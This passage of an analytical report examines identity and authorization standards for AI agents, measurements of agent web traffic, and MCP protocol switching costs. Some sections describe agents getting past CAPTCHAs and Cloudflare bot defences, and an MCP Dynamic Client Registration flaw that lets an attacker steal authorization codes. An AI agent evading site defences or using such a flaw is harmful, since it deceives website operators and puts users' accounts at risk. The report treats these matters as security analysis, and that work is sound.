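The hotel learns which anchor approved the agent, but not which operator runs it, and it can't use the credentials to link one visit to another. It can still limit each agent's requests and turn away agents whose anchor has lax standards, but it can't single out a competitor's agent or a consumer group's price checker, because all agents with the same anchor look alike.

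The limits work only if registration is expensive enough. Suppose a hotel allows 1,000 requests a day for each credential and a scraper wants 50,000. The scraper needs 50 registrations, which cost $5,000 at $100 each but $50 at $1 each. Higher fees keep out more scrapers, but they also keep out more charities. Rescorla and Barnes also warn that operators could pool their credentials and that some kinds of abuse become harder to spot. They describe the design as early and say it has not yet had significant security analysis.

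Anonymity doesn't remove the gatekeeper either. Bots need a few widely accepted anchors because their operators don't want to register separately with thousands of websites. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large CDN could act as its own anchor, but a small site could not because bots wouldn't bother to register with it. Such a CDN couldn't follow an endorsed operator from site to site, which would limit its power considerably, but it would still control admission because it could refuse to endorse an operator.

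For the Lisbon booking, the larger problem is that the system can't be used to audit a particular bot. If the reservation agent books the wrong week, an anonymous credential shows only that some approved agent visited. Anonymous credentials therefore suit agents that read pages or compare prices, where websites mainly need protection from heavy traffic. A booking creates obligations, so the hotel has a good reason to ask for a signature at that point. A website could let agents read its cancellation terms with an anonymous credential but require a signature before they reserve a room.

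The working group scheduled 40 minutes for each of the two designs at its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026). Six weeks later, it adopted Meunier and Major's draft. The July version of Rescorla and Barnes's proposal expires on 20 January 2027. If they let it lapse and nobody replaces it, websites will have one less way to limit bots without identifying them, and CDNs will have less reason to keep room for anonymous agents in their default settings.

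## Agent identity inside companies and in payments

When an agent books a hotel for an employee, a valid web signature lets the hotel identify the agent's operator. The employer's travel system and the employee's bank also need to verify which person the agent is acting for and what she allowed it to do. Companies and payment firms have built separate schemes for this. Other developers want credentials that strangers can check without sharing a login system or a card network.

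### Borrowed logins

People now commonly share their own passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also warns about long-lived API keys, roughly passwords for software, which work for anyone who obtains them. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) mentions a breach at Moltbook, a social network for agents, that exposed 1.5 million agent tokens.

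Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes a sensible alternative in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). Every agent would get its own identity. If an agent is working for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

### A company token, step by step

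Such a scheme usually has three parts. The SPIFFE framework gives running programs cryptographic identities, known as workload identities. OAuth provides tokens that grant limited access. A directory lists the company's agents and their permissions.

Suppose the assistant has to enter the Lisbon trip in the employer's travel system. The steps below follow the order in Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, with invented details:

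1. The assistant starts on one of the employer's cloud machines. An identity service checks the machine and the program, then gives the assistant a SPIFFE credential that lasts an hour.
2. The employee logs in and asks for the trip.
3. The assistant sends its credential and evidence of her login to the company's authorization server.
4. The server looks up both of them in the directory and issues a token for this job.
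5. The travel system checks the token and records both names in its log.

| Part of the token | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `login.employer.example` | Identifies the employer, which is the operator here |
| Subject | The employee | Identifies the person the agent is acting for |
| Actor | The travel assistant | Identifies the agent |
| Audience | The travel system | Stops other systems from accepting the token |
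| Scope | Create trips | Limits what the agent can do |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Limits how long a stolen token works |

The scope in this example is too broad to specify her limit of €180 a night. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, could add the limit, but the travel system would need to be able to process the extra field.

The employer can revoke the assistant's access by disabling its directory entry. If it does so at noon, a token issued at 11:55 will still work until 12:05, unless the travel system checks with the authorization server on every request. That delay is much shorter than the 24 hours for which a CDN might keep accepting a stolen web-signing key.

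A company can also put a proxy between the agent and its systems. The proxy attaches the credential to each request, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. Neither short-lived tokens nor a proxy can stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Thakker also warns that if all agents share one credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the logs. A company could therefore register every agent and still be unable to tell which one took a given action. The share of logged agent actions that identify both the agent and the person is a better measure of adoption than the number of registered agents.

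### When the agent passes the job on

The employer's token is much less useful once the assistant hands the booking to the travel firm. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* distinguishes between one agent acting for one person, which OAuth can handle, and a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B calls C. OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020, lets a token list earlier agents in the chain but requires the receiving system to ignore them when deciding on access.

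NIST names two newer specifications that could help. Transaction Tokens would carry the original authorization along the chain and narrow it at each step. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant builds on OAuth and lets one application give another access based on a login from a company's identity system. The two companies still have to trust the same identity system. A hotel chain might arrange that with a large corporate customer, but not with every employer whose staff need a room.

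In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, described a gap between what people expect of the identity layer and what companies have deployed. An internet draft by Sharif lists gaps in the standards for showing which agent acted, whether it had authority and whether others can verify the evidence. The draft is informational and defines no protocol to fill those gaps.

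Consumers have even fewer ways to identify their agents to a business. A business can't put a stranger's agent in its own directory, and if the stranger has given the agent a password, the business may not realise it is dealing with an agent. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would bind an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

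### Who owns the directory

OAuth is the clear leader for delegation inside companies. SPIFFE is the strongest open standard for workload identity, though companies can also use their cloud provider's own system. Commercial lock-in is most likely in the directory, because it holds the agents' permissions and the company's rules about who may approve what. These are harder to move than a token format.

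Many identity vendors, including Microsoft and Okta, are building such directories. When Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025, it said agents built with its Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry would get identities automatically. A company that already manages its staff accounts through Microsoft would then have an agent directory without choosing one. System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), an existing standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across systems, could make directories easier to replace if vendors fully support it for agents.

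### NIST's voluntary blueprint

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. They named MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE among the candidates, and asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to protect its logs from tampering. The project would begin with agents inside companies, such as an employee's assistant, and leave "external agents from untrusted sources", such as a travel firm's reservation agent, for later.

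NIST also launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative that month, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Neither the initiative nor the project requires companies to do anything.

The proposal drew over 600 responses. On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten principles with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they cover consumer as well as company uses, a wider scope than in February. The main ideas are:

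- each agent has its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it
- its access is minimal, temporary and revocable
- a person gets involved when the stakes are high
- what the agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try
- its actions go into a record that it can't alter

These ten principles cover most of what is needed in the Lisbon dispute, but they are voluntary and don't specify a format. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations, followed by a voluntary practice guide with working examples. The examples could still be influential, because a security team with little time will often copy a tested design.

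The next relevant publication, MeriTalk's early November article *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, describes plans to update NIST's incident guidance and study what logs investigators need when agents cause harm. This guidance is also voluntary. Searching only for "AI" may miss some of this work, because a September executive order required federal agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence" ("SI"), and NIST has renamed the identity project to match.

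### One payment mandate, step by step

A card payment already tells the bank who is paying. The newer schemes try to show that an agent was involved and what its user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, does this with signed records called mandates. In that first version, the Lisbon booking could go as follows if the employee won't be available to approve the final room:

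1. The assistant writes out her request for two refundable nights in Lisbon at under €180 a night. She checks this "intent mandate" and signs it with a key on her phone. It has an expiry time.
2. The hotel offers a room and signs a "cart mandate" containing the price and details of the booking.
3. The assistant compares the offer with her request and, if they match, asks her wallet provider for a way to pay.
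4. A "payment mandate" tells the bank and card network that an agent took part and that she wasn't present.
5. The bank decides whether to approve the payment, and the hotel confirms the room.

The user and the hotel thus issue the main records themselves. The hotel and its payment processor can check her signature, and the bank can use the payment mandate to judge the risk. The records also show whether the agent made a mistake, such as choosing a non-refundable room when the intent mandate called for a refundable one, or the user did, such as signing for the wrong week. They are much better evidence than an ordinary card receipt, but the request is partly in plain language, so people can still disagree about what "the first week of June" means.

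The mandates are weaker on the operator's identity. Google expected companies to start with their own lists of trusted agents and wallet providers, so a new operator could face the same problem as with a CDN's approved list. Revocation is also fairly blunt. The surest way to stop a purchase before the intent mandate expires is for the wallet provider or bank to block the means of payment, which could stop her other purchases too.

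OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. It is unrelated to IBM's older protocol with the same initials. Stripe can issue a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. This prevents a rogue agent from spending the employee's money elsewhere. But a token that lets the hotel charge up to €360 would also pay for a booking in the wrong week, because the token limits the payment but doesn't include her signed instructions.

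The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed web requests to help shops recognise approved agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token tied to the agent, and its Verifiable Intent credential records what the user authorised. *The Protocol wars*, a newsletter by hectormart, describes a purchasing agent that can't pay because one system requires Mastercard's credential, the payment processor uses Visa's framework and the agent's own platform uses Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. The newsletter presents this as a problem companies already have, but its example names no company, so it is better evidence that the schemes can conflict than of how often they do.

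Payment companies are also backing more than one scheme. According to Ruan, the supporters of x402, a protocol for very small payments between agents, include Google, Visa and Stripe, all of which also promote other schemes. A count of backers therefore overstates commitment to any one scheme. Payment volume under each scheme would be a far more useful measure, especially if it separated purchases a person approved on the spot from those an agent made alone.

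### Credentials without a central issuer

A decentralised identifier (DID) is an identifier that its owner can link to public keys without a central registry's permission. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that others can check. The employer could issue a credential stating that the assistant may book a room for this employee at up to €180 a night, and the hotel could check it without joining the employer's login system. The employer could revoke the credential by changing a published status record. The hotel would still need to know that the issuer was the employer.

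Part of that last problem already has a solution. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees codes that identify companies in financial transactions, including a version in the form of a verifiable credential. GLEIF staff contributed to a paper on agents in payments by Griffin, McKenna and colleagues (2026). The hotel could use a company code to identify the employer, but not to check what the employee had allowed.

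There is little data on adoption of these credentials. cheqd (2026), an identity company, reports that about 27,000 MCP servers and agents are registered under KYA-OS, a scheme for agent identity and delegation, but these may not all be in use. Ruan reports that only 12 per cent of Moltbook's 770,000 registered agents were active during one study. At the same rate, about 3,200 of the KYA-OS registrations would be active.

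All 27,000 identifiers are also under one web domain, `knowthat.ai`. Although the format is decentralised, anyone checking these identifiers depends on that domain staying online. cheqd writes that an overnight switch to another identifier system would break every service relying on the current one, so even this small scheme already has an installed base.

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared the competing protocols using GitHub stars, package downloads and programming activity as of 19 November. It found that tool access and communication had largely converged on MCP and A2A, while identity and delegation had many approaches and no clear winner. It also found that heavily announced specifications were often not widely used. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes DIDs and verifiable credentials, published a summary on 1 December.

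Edwards runs two identity companies, cheqd and Authrty, so he benefits if readers think the contest is still open. But he reports that Web Bot Auth, which uses neither DIDs nor verifiable credentials, has the most downloads of the identity efforts. This finding is more believable because it doesn't help his companies. The download lead doesn't settle the contest over delegation, which Web Bot Auth doesn't cover.

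Edwards calls the situation a "land grab". Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication than one might expect between two of the main web standards bodies. Both can be right, because standards bodies can divide up the work while companies compete over the products. An analyst looking at a long list of agent standards should therefore check which ones do the same job before counting them as rivals.

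### How settled is each layer?

| Layer | State in December 2026 | Leading schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation inside a company | One leader | OAuth |
| Workload identity | One leading open standard, with alternatives | SPIFFE |
| Agent directories | Several | Products from Microsoft, Okta and others |
| Delegation across companies | None | Newer OAuth extensions are candidates |
| Agent payments | Several | Schemes from Visa, Mastercard, Google, and OpenAI with Stripe |
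| Identity in open networks | None | DID-based schemes are candidates |

Fintech Brain Food's *The Agentic Payments Map* calls commerce protocols the most mature of the payment protocols for agents. Their maturity doesn't mean the market has settled on one, because several well-funded schemes can work at once. The hotel most needs proof of delegation in the rows without a leader.

### Signs that a layer is closing

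A clause in a payment network's contract could be the fastest route to lock-in. Analysts can compare successive editions of the networks' rules for places where "may" has become "must". Changes in who pays for disputed purchases matter just as much. Suppose a hotel takes 1,000 agent bookings a month at €360 each, and customers successfully dispute 1 per cent of them. If the bank bears the loss, the hotel gains nothing from supporting a particular credential. If a new rule shifts the loss to hotels without that credential, the hotel stands to lose €3,600 a month and will probably pay €1,000 a month for software that supports it, even though the credential is still formally optional. Networks usually announce such rules before they take effect, so this is a leading indicator.

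Bundling is harder to date, because a vendor can switch on a feature for new customers long before most existing customers use it. The useful things to record are which identity scheme a dominant product turns on by default, whether customers can replace it, and whether rival directories can read its entries. Counts of agent identities can mislead, because the total will rise if Microsoft gives every new agent an identity, even if no other system ever checks one. Lock-in is closer when outside software starts refusing agents that lack an identity from that vendor.

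Buyers can make voluntary guidance binding without a new law by writing it into contracts. US defence contractors, for example, have to follow NIST's guidelines on protecting sensitive information because their contracts require it. NIST's practice guide for agents could become binding in the same way, as could industry guidance such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). An analyst could take a fixed sample of public tenders and corporate security questionnaires every six months and count how many mention agent identity.

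The wording of buyers' requests matters more than their number. A buyer that asks for "revocable credentials that identify both agent and user" lets suppliers choose a scheme, while a buyer that asks for a named vendor's agent directory makes that choice for them. If requests for named directories spread before any format exists for delegation across companies, suppliers will build around directories that outside companies can't use.

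## The share of web traffic that comes from agents

A hotel has little reason to care about identity schemes until agents make up a noticeable share of its website's visitors. Bots of every kind make about 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, a figure that some news reports in June 2026 mistakenly cited as evidence that agents had overtaken people across the whole web. On two networks that have separate figures for agents that click buttons and fill in forms, these agents account for less than 2 per cent of AI traffic, and so for an even smaller share of all traffic.

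### Five kinds of visitor

| Visitor | Example on the hotel's website | Usual way to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A guest reads the cancellation terms | Ordinary browser, irregular typing and mouse movement |
| Ordinary bot | A search engine indexes the site | Declared name and known internet addresses |
| AI crawler | OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages to train models | Declared name and known internet addresses |
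| Fetcher | ChatGPT-User gets the terms because somebody asked ChatGPT about them | Declared name and known internet addresses |
| Agent | The reservation agent fills in the booking form | A signature or name if it gives one, otherwise its browser and behaviour |

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between AI systems that crawl, those that fetch and those that act. *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* (Shrivastava, 2026) gives similar categories from Fastly, another CDN.

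Companies that sell bot protection use these names differently. HUMAN Security puts fetchers in a category called "AI scrapers". DataDome's "AI agent traffic" includes crawlers, and two of Meta's crawlers produced almost half of that traffic in the third quarter of 2026.

Besides a visitor's declared name and internet address, a CDN can examine details the browser reports, such as screen size and fonts, and the opening message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the visitor's software. Cloudflare turns such signals into a score from 1 to 99, where a low score means the visitor is probably automated, according to Botcrawl's *Cloudflare Says Bots Are 57% of Web Traffic but They Are Wrong*. The published share of bots therefore depends partly on the score below which Cloudflare counts a visitor as a bot.

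Such signals can also show that a sender is using a false name. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests sent under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from other sources.

### Agents in ordinary browsers

If the employee's assistant runs in a browser on her own laptop, the hotel sees her internet address and a common browser. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how well a website could still tell agents from human visitors. They built a test site with flight-booking, shopping and forum tasks, ran seven agents through it 1,000 times each, and had 56 students do the same tasks.

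A classifier that used only browser details scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because three of the agents could look identical when they ran on the same machine. A classifier that used behaviour scored over 0.999. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's pointers moved across the page. Several agents pasted text or filled in fields programmatically, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keys.

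The near-perfect score applies only to the kinds of task the classifier was trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on shopping and forums and tested it on flight booking, the score for behaviour alone fell to 0.63, although adding browser details raised it to 0.97. The classifier was also trained on only those seven agents. A developer could also program an agent to move its pointer more like a person.

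They also switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. Six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The tools fully blocked only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think it was probably blocked because it identifies itself. If so, this kind of blocking gives agents a reason not to identify themselves. The test doesn't show how many agents Cloudflare's traffic statistics miss, because the free tools mostly target known AI bots and Cloudflare may recognise others without blocking them.

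Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents against defences such as CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, and some agents got past every defence. A combination of network and browser details could still distinguish all six from people, and features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot. Current agents are detectable in principle, but a website with ordinary defences will miss many of them.

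### What the 57.5 per cent counts

Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* dashboard labels its main bot figure as a share of "HTTP requests for HTML pages". Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as any non-human traffic, so the figure includes search engines and uptime monitors as well as agents.

Cloudflare also publishes bots' share of all requests, which is much lower. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) puts it at 34.8 per cent for June 2026, the same month as the 57.5 per cent figure. One likely reason is that a person's browser also requests a page's images and scripts, while a simple bot may request only the HTML. If 40 people each load a page with nine other files, and 60 bots load only the HTML, the bots make 60 per cent of the HTML requests but 13 per cent of all requests.

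Mixing the two series can suggest a surge that didn't happen. FlowingData (2026) compared the June announcement with a figure of 30 per cent from nine months earlier and asked whether bots would reach 90 per cent next year. But the 30 per cent was a share of all requests, while the June figure came from the other series. Bots' share of all requests rose from 30.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 35.5 per cent a year later, a substantial but much slower increase.

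AI bots, which are counted separately, made an average of 4.2 per cent of HTML requests in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025). Googlebot, which serves both Google's search engine and its AI models, made another 4.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues give 8.7 per cent for AI bots in 2025, which is the sum of these two figures. They also state that 38.7 per cent of the top million websites received AI bot traffic in 2024. Elsewhere they give the same figure as the share of web traffic that came from AI bots, but only the first version is plausible.

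More recently, TechnologyChecker put AI bots at about 34 per cent of bot traffic in the four weeks to 1 August 2026. That would be about 12 per cent of all requests if "bot traffic" means every bot, but less if it means only those Cloudflare has verified. Most AI bot traffic is still crawling. Cloudflare attributes 48 per cent of AI crawling in the third quarter to training, 39 per cent to mixed purposes and under 4 per cent to user requests.

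Even the split by purpose is uncertain. Anthropic's fetcher alone made 5.7 per cent of all verified-bot requests in September. AI bots are only some of the verified bots, so its share of AI requests should be even larger, yet the figure for all user requests is only 4 per cent. The two series probably cover different sets of bots.

### The dispute over the bot majority

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, announced on 3 June that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the first time, and credited the growth of agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reported that he called the data "a bit messy" in a second post, but the article attributed the whole 57.4 per cent then on the dashboard to "agentic bots".

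flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that Prince presented a figure for HTML pages as a fact about the whole internet, although his own dashboard showed that people made about two-thirds of all requests. It also calls the agentic share "tiny". The accusation of lying goes too far, since the public chart carries the correct label, but the rest of the criticism is right.

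The claim of a historic first is doubtful even for HTML pages. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that Cloudflare's own annual review showed non-AI bots ahead of people on this measure at the start of 2025. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Thales, a French security company, dates the crossover to 2023 and put bots at 53 per cent of traffic in its 2026 report. Thales counts traffic to the applications it protects, which attract more bots than the average website.

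Botcrawl argues that 57 per cent is too low, because a bot that behaves like a person is counted as human. It also points out that Cloudflare sells bot protection and benefits from alarm about bots. Botcrawl has a similar interest, since it promotes its own monitoring product. Undetected bots are still a problem for all these figures, though Botcrawl doesn't know how many there are either.

The share of requests that comes from agents is also a poor guide to how many people use them. SiliconANGLE gives the example of someone who visits four or five websites to buy shoes, while a chatbot might search up to 5,000. If 999 shoppers visit five sites each and one uses such a chatbot, that shopper accounts for half the visits. In IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), Sandi Besen of IBM Research suggests 20 searches for one question. If that meant 20 site visits, 200 of the 1,000 shoppers would have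 to use a chatbot to produce half the visits.

National figures can also mislead. TechnologyChecker found that in June bots made 76.6 per cent of requests in Singapore and 11.8 per cent in Mexico. Bots run in data centres, and Singapore has many of them, so its figure shows little about how often people there use agents.

### Where a 7,851 per cent rise started

HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) has a separate category for AI agents and agentic browsers, which are browsers with a built-in agent. It reports that their traffic grew 7,851 per cent from 2024 to 2025, or almost eightyfold. HUMAN says 2024 began from "a very low base" but does not give the number.

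Its other figures allow a rough estimate of agents' share. In 2025, training crawlers made 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic and scrapers 31.9 per cent, which leaves about 0.6 per cent for agents. Dividing that by 79.5, the factor by which agent traffic grew, gives the 2024 level, which was about 0.0075 per cent of the AI-driven traffic of 2025. For every 13,000 AI-driven requests in 2025, about 80 came from agents, compared with about one agent request in 2024.

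By December 2025, agents accounted for 1.7 per cent of AI-driven traffic on HUMAN's network, so their share of all traffic must have been smaller. But MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes HUMAN's chief executive as saying that about 2 per cent of the online traffic the company observed was agentic. He may have been using a broader definition or the wrong denominator, and HUMAN's written report is the safer source.

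Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports newer data from DataDome, whose network received nearly 25 billion AI requests in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5 per cent more than in the second. Agentic browsers made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. If a third of the quarter's AI requests came in September, agentic browsers made about 0.7 per cent of that month's AI requests.

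Meta's agent, Muse, became fully available on 22 September and accounted for over 40 per cent of that month's increase. Without Muse, agentic browser traffic still tripled in a month. Traffic from Comet, Perplexity's browser, fell 65 per cent between July and September. One launch can change the whole series, so an analyst should report the series with and without the newest product.

Fastly's figures are less specific because they combine crawlers, fetchers and agents. AI-related requests on its network rose about 30 per cent between January and May 2026, roughly 6.5 times as fast as human traffic.

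| Network | What it counts | Out of | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | All bots | Requests for HTML pages | About 57.5% (June 2026) |
| Cloudflare | All bots | All requests | 35.5% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Cloudflare | AI bots, without Googlebot | Requests for HTML pages | 4.2% (2025 average) |
| HUMAN | Agents and agentic browsers | AI-driven traffic | 1.7% (December 2025) |
| DataDome | Agentic browsers | AI requests | About 0.7% (September 2026, estimated) |

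No two rows share both a numerator and a denominator, so the difference between any two is meaningless. The networks also serve different customers. Over 95 per cent of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN saw in 2025 went to shops, media companies and travel businesses.

### Correcting for detection errors

Suppose a detector tries to measure agents' share of all requests. It catches some agents and misses others, and it wrongly flags some requests from people and ordinary bots. The measured share is:

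measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The detection rate is the proportion of agents' requests that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of all other requests that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here is an example with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and 1,000 requests at each date:

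| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 15% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Agents' requests flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Other requests flagged by mistake | 45 | 42.5 |
| Measured share | 10.5% | 10.25% |

Agents' share rose by half, but the measured share fell slightly. This could happen if people switched from cloud agents that identify themselves to agents on their own laptops. If the analyst corrects the later measurement but still assumes 60 per cent detection, the result is 9.5 per cent, which looks like a decline. With the correct detection rate of 40 per cent, the formula gives (10.25 − 5) / (40 − 5), which is 15 per cent.

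The correction is least reliable when agents are rare, as they are now. If their true share is 1 per cent, the detection rate is 60 per cent and the false-positive rate is 5 per cent, the measured share is 5.55 per cent, and almost nine in ten flagged requests are false positives. An analyst who assumes a false-positive rate of 4 per cent will estimate the true share at 2.8 per cent, and one who assumes 6 per cent will get a negative number.

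The false-positive rate may be higher than five per cent. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems made errors on real traffic, causing "soft block" rates of 7 to 15 per cent. The error rates in companies' traffic statistics may be different, but the study shows that false positives can easily outnumber agents.

To estimate the two error rates, a CDN could regularly test its detector on traffic from known agents and people, much as Wang and colleagues did with theirs. It should weight each agent's result by that agent's traffic. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of one agent's requests and 10 per cent of another's, and the second agent makes three-quarters of the requests. The detector catches 30 per cent of the two agents' combined requests, but a simple average would give 50 per cent.

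Better detection can also look like growth in agent traffic. Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests jumped from under 2.6 per cent in May 2026 to 12.7 per cent in June, and TechnologyChecker thinks this was because Cloudflare had begun to verify Anthropic's fetcher. The bot share of all requests rose by about two percentage points on 24 September and stayed near 40 per cent for the rest of the month. It rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which suggests a change in classification rather than in behaviour. If more operators start signing their agents' requests, CDNs will recognise more of them, and measured shares will rise even if the agents make no more visits.

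### Pressure on websites

Websites face more pressure to identify agents that visit forms, accounts and payment pages than agents that visit ordinary pages. On HUMAN's network in 2025, 77 per cent of agents' activity was on product and search pages, 8.8 per cent on account pages, 5 per cent on login pages and 2.3 per cent at checkout. In DataDome's sample of Muse traffic, 8.9 per cent of requests reached sensitive pages, mostly forms. Travel businesses received 19.2 per cent of the agent traffic HUMAN recorded, so hotels are likely to face this pressure earlier than most businesses.

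An analyst could follow a fixed group of hotels, shops and banks and count agents' visits to their websites each month. Counting visits instead of requests would keep an agent that loads hundreds of pages from dominating the total. The number of visits matters as well as the share, because if human traffic doubles, the agents' share falls but 10,000 agent bookings still create just as many possible disputes.

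Websites are already turning more bots away. According to TechnologyChecker, the share of crawler requests that received a 4xx error, which can mean that the site refused the request, rose from 14.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 37.3 per cent a year later. Some of these errors only mean that a page doesn't exist, and the figure covers crawlers rather than agents, but it is good evidence that websites respond when automated traffic becomes a burden.

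Traffic figures can't show which identity scheme websites will choose. A hotel with a growing number of agent visitors could ask for Web Bot Auth signatures, accept anonymous credentials, rely on its CDN's approved list or block all data-centre addresses. Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* separately tracks the adoption of agent standards on popular websites, which is better evidence of whether one scheme is becoming dominant.

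The share of web traffic that comes from agents doesn't show whether a scheme can still be changed, which depends partly on how many separate decisions a change would need. Agents could make 5 per cent of requests whether four CDNs check signatures for every website or 100,000 websites have each written their own checks, but a change would need far more separate decisions in the second case.

Agents' share of web traffic can fall because agent protocols are succeeding. If a hotel opens an MCP server and an assistant books through it, the assistant no longer needs to load the hotel's web pages. Analysts should therefore compare web traffic with MCP calls before concluding that people are using agents less.

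A sharp rise in agents' visits to booking and payment pages is still a useful early warning, and a regulator who sees one should check the CDNs' default settings straight away.

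## Switching costs and backward compatibility

When agents start reaching more booking and payment pages, the time a regulator has to act depends partly on the cost of changing a protocol. Analysts usually measure that cost only after a switch, but some of it is already visible in three recent episodes in agent protocols.

### A flawed method that stays as a fallback

Before an assistant can request an employee's approval to use a hotel-search service, the service's authorization server must be able to identify the assistant and must have an address for sending the result. In March 2025, MCP adopted Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) for this. The assistant registers itself by sending a return address, and the server gives it an ID. This suited MCP because nobody could register every desktop program, code editor and cloud agent with every service by hand.

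The weak point is the return address. If a server accepts any return address, an attacker can register his own and send the employee a link to the genuine login page. When she approves the request, the server sends the attacker a code that he can exchange for access to her account.

In November 2025, the maintainers made Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) the preferred method. Under CIMD, a program's ID is the web address of a file that lists the program's return addresses, and the authorization server fetches that file. An attacker can publish a file but can't add an address to a well-known assistant's file. The maintainers kept DCR as a fallback. In July 2026 they formally deprecated it, marking it for removal, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) it remains available for authorization servers that don't support CIMD.

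*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how safely servers use DCR. The team searched two indexes of internet-connected systems and found 28,715 possible MCP servers, of which 7,973 answered an MCP opening message correctly. Of those, 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised DCR. After removing duplicates, servers that failed and servers behind strict corporate access controls, the team had 119 servers it could test from start to finish.

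The researchers connected to each server with an ordinary MCP client and their own accounts, recorded the traffic and sent altered requests, such as a registration with a foreign return address. They checked all 379 alerts from their tool by hand and rejected 54. They found at least one DCR flaw on 115 of the 119 servers (96.6 per cent), and 114 servers accepted any return address from anyone.

That percentage applies only to servers that support DCR and that outsiders could test. It doesn't cover the 2,312 servers that use fixed keys or the 3,233 that have no authentication. The team also had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate controls, which may be better run than the rest.

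DCR can also be used without the flaw. Zhou and colleagues recommend accepting only return addresses that match approved patterns, which operators can do today without changing MCP, though few had done so. Bucknall and colleagues report that DCR came to be seen as too demanding for server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly.

Keeping Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) as a fallback also weakens its replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD). If an authorization server supports both methods, an attacker can choose DCR, so adding CIMD does little for security until the operator switches DCR off. But switching it off locks out every assistant that supports only DCR.

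### A fix that would have stopped local servers from starting

One proposed fix for the flaw that OX Security reported in April 2026 would have let clients start a server on the user's own machine only if it had a manifest, a file describing the server. Every server author would have had to publish a manifest, and every client developer would have had to enforce the rule. Until they did, no existing local server would have started.

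Anthropic replied that the flaw was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol's trust model leaves it to application developers to protect a client's settings. The maintainers later clarified this position in MCP's security policy.

Since Anthropic's stated reason was the trust model, outsiders can't tell how much the disruption influenced its decision. The proposal was also unusually abrupt. Clients could have shown a warning for a year before refusing to start servers without a manifest, so that server authors could publish manifests at different times. Bucknall and colleagues similarly suggest that SDKs alert users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server.

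### One header in two formats

The format of Web Bot Auth's `Signature-Agent` header, which points to an agent's public keys, changed while the standard was still a draft:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Old | `"https://reservations.example"` |
| Current | `sig1="https://reservations.example"` |

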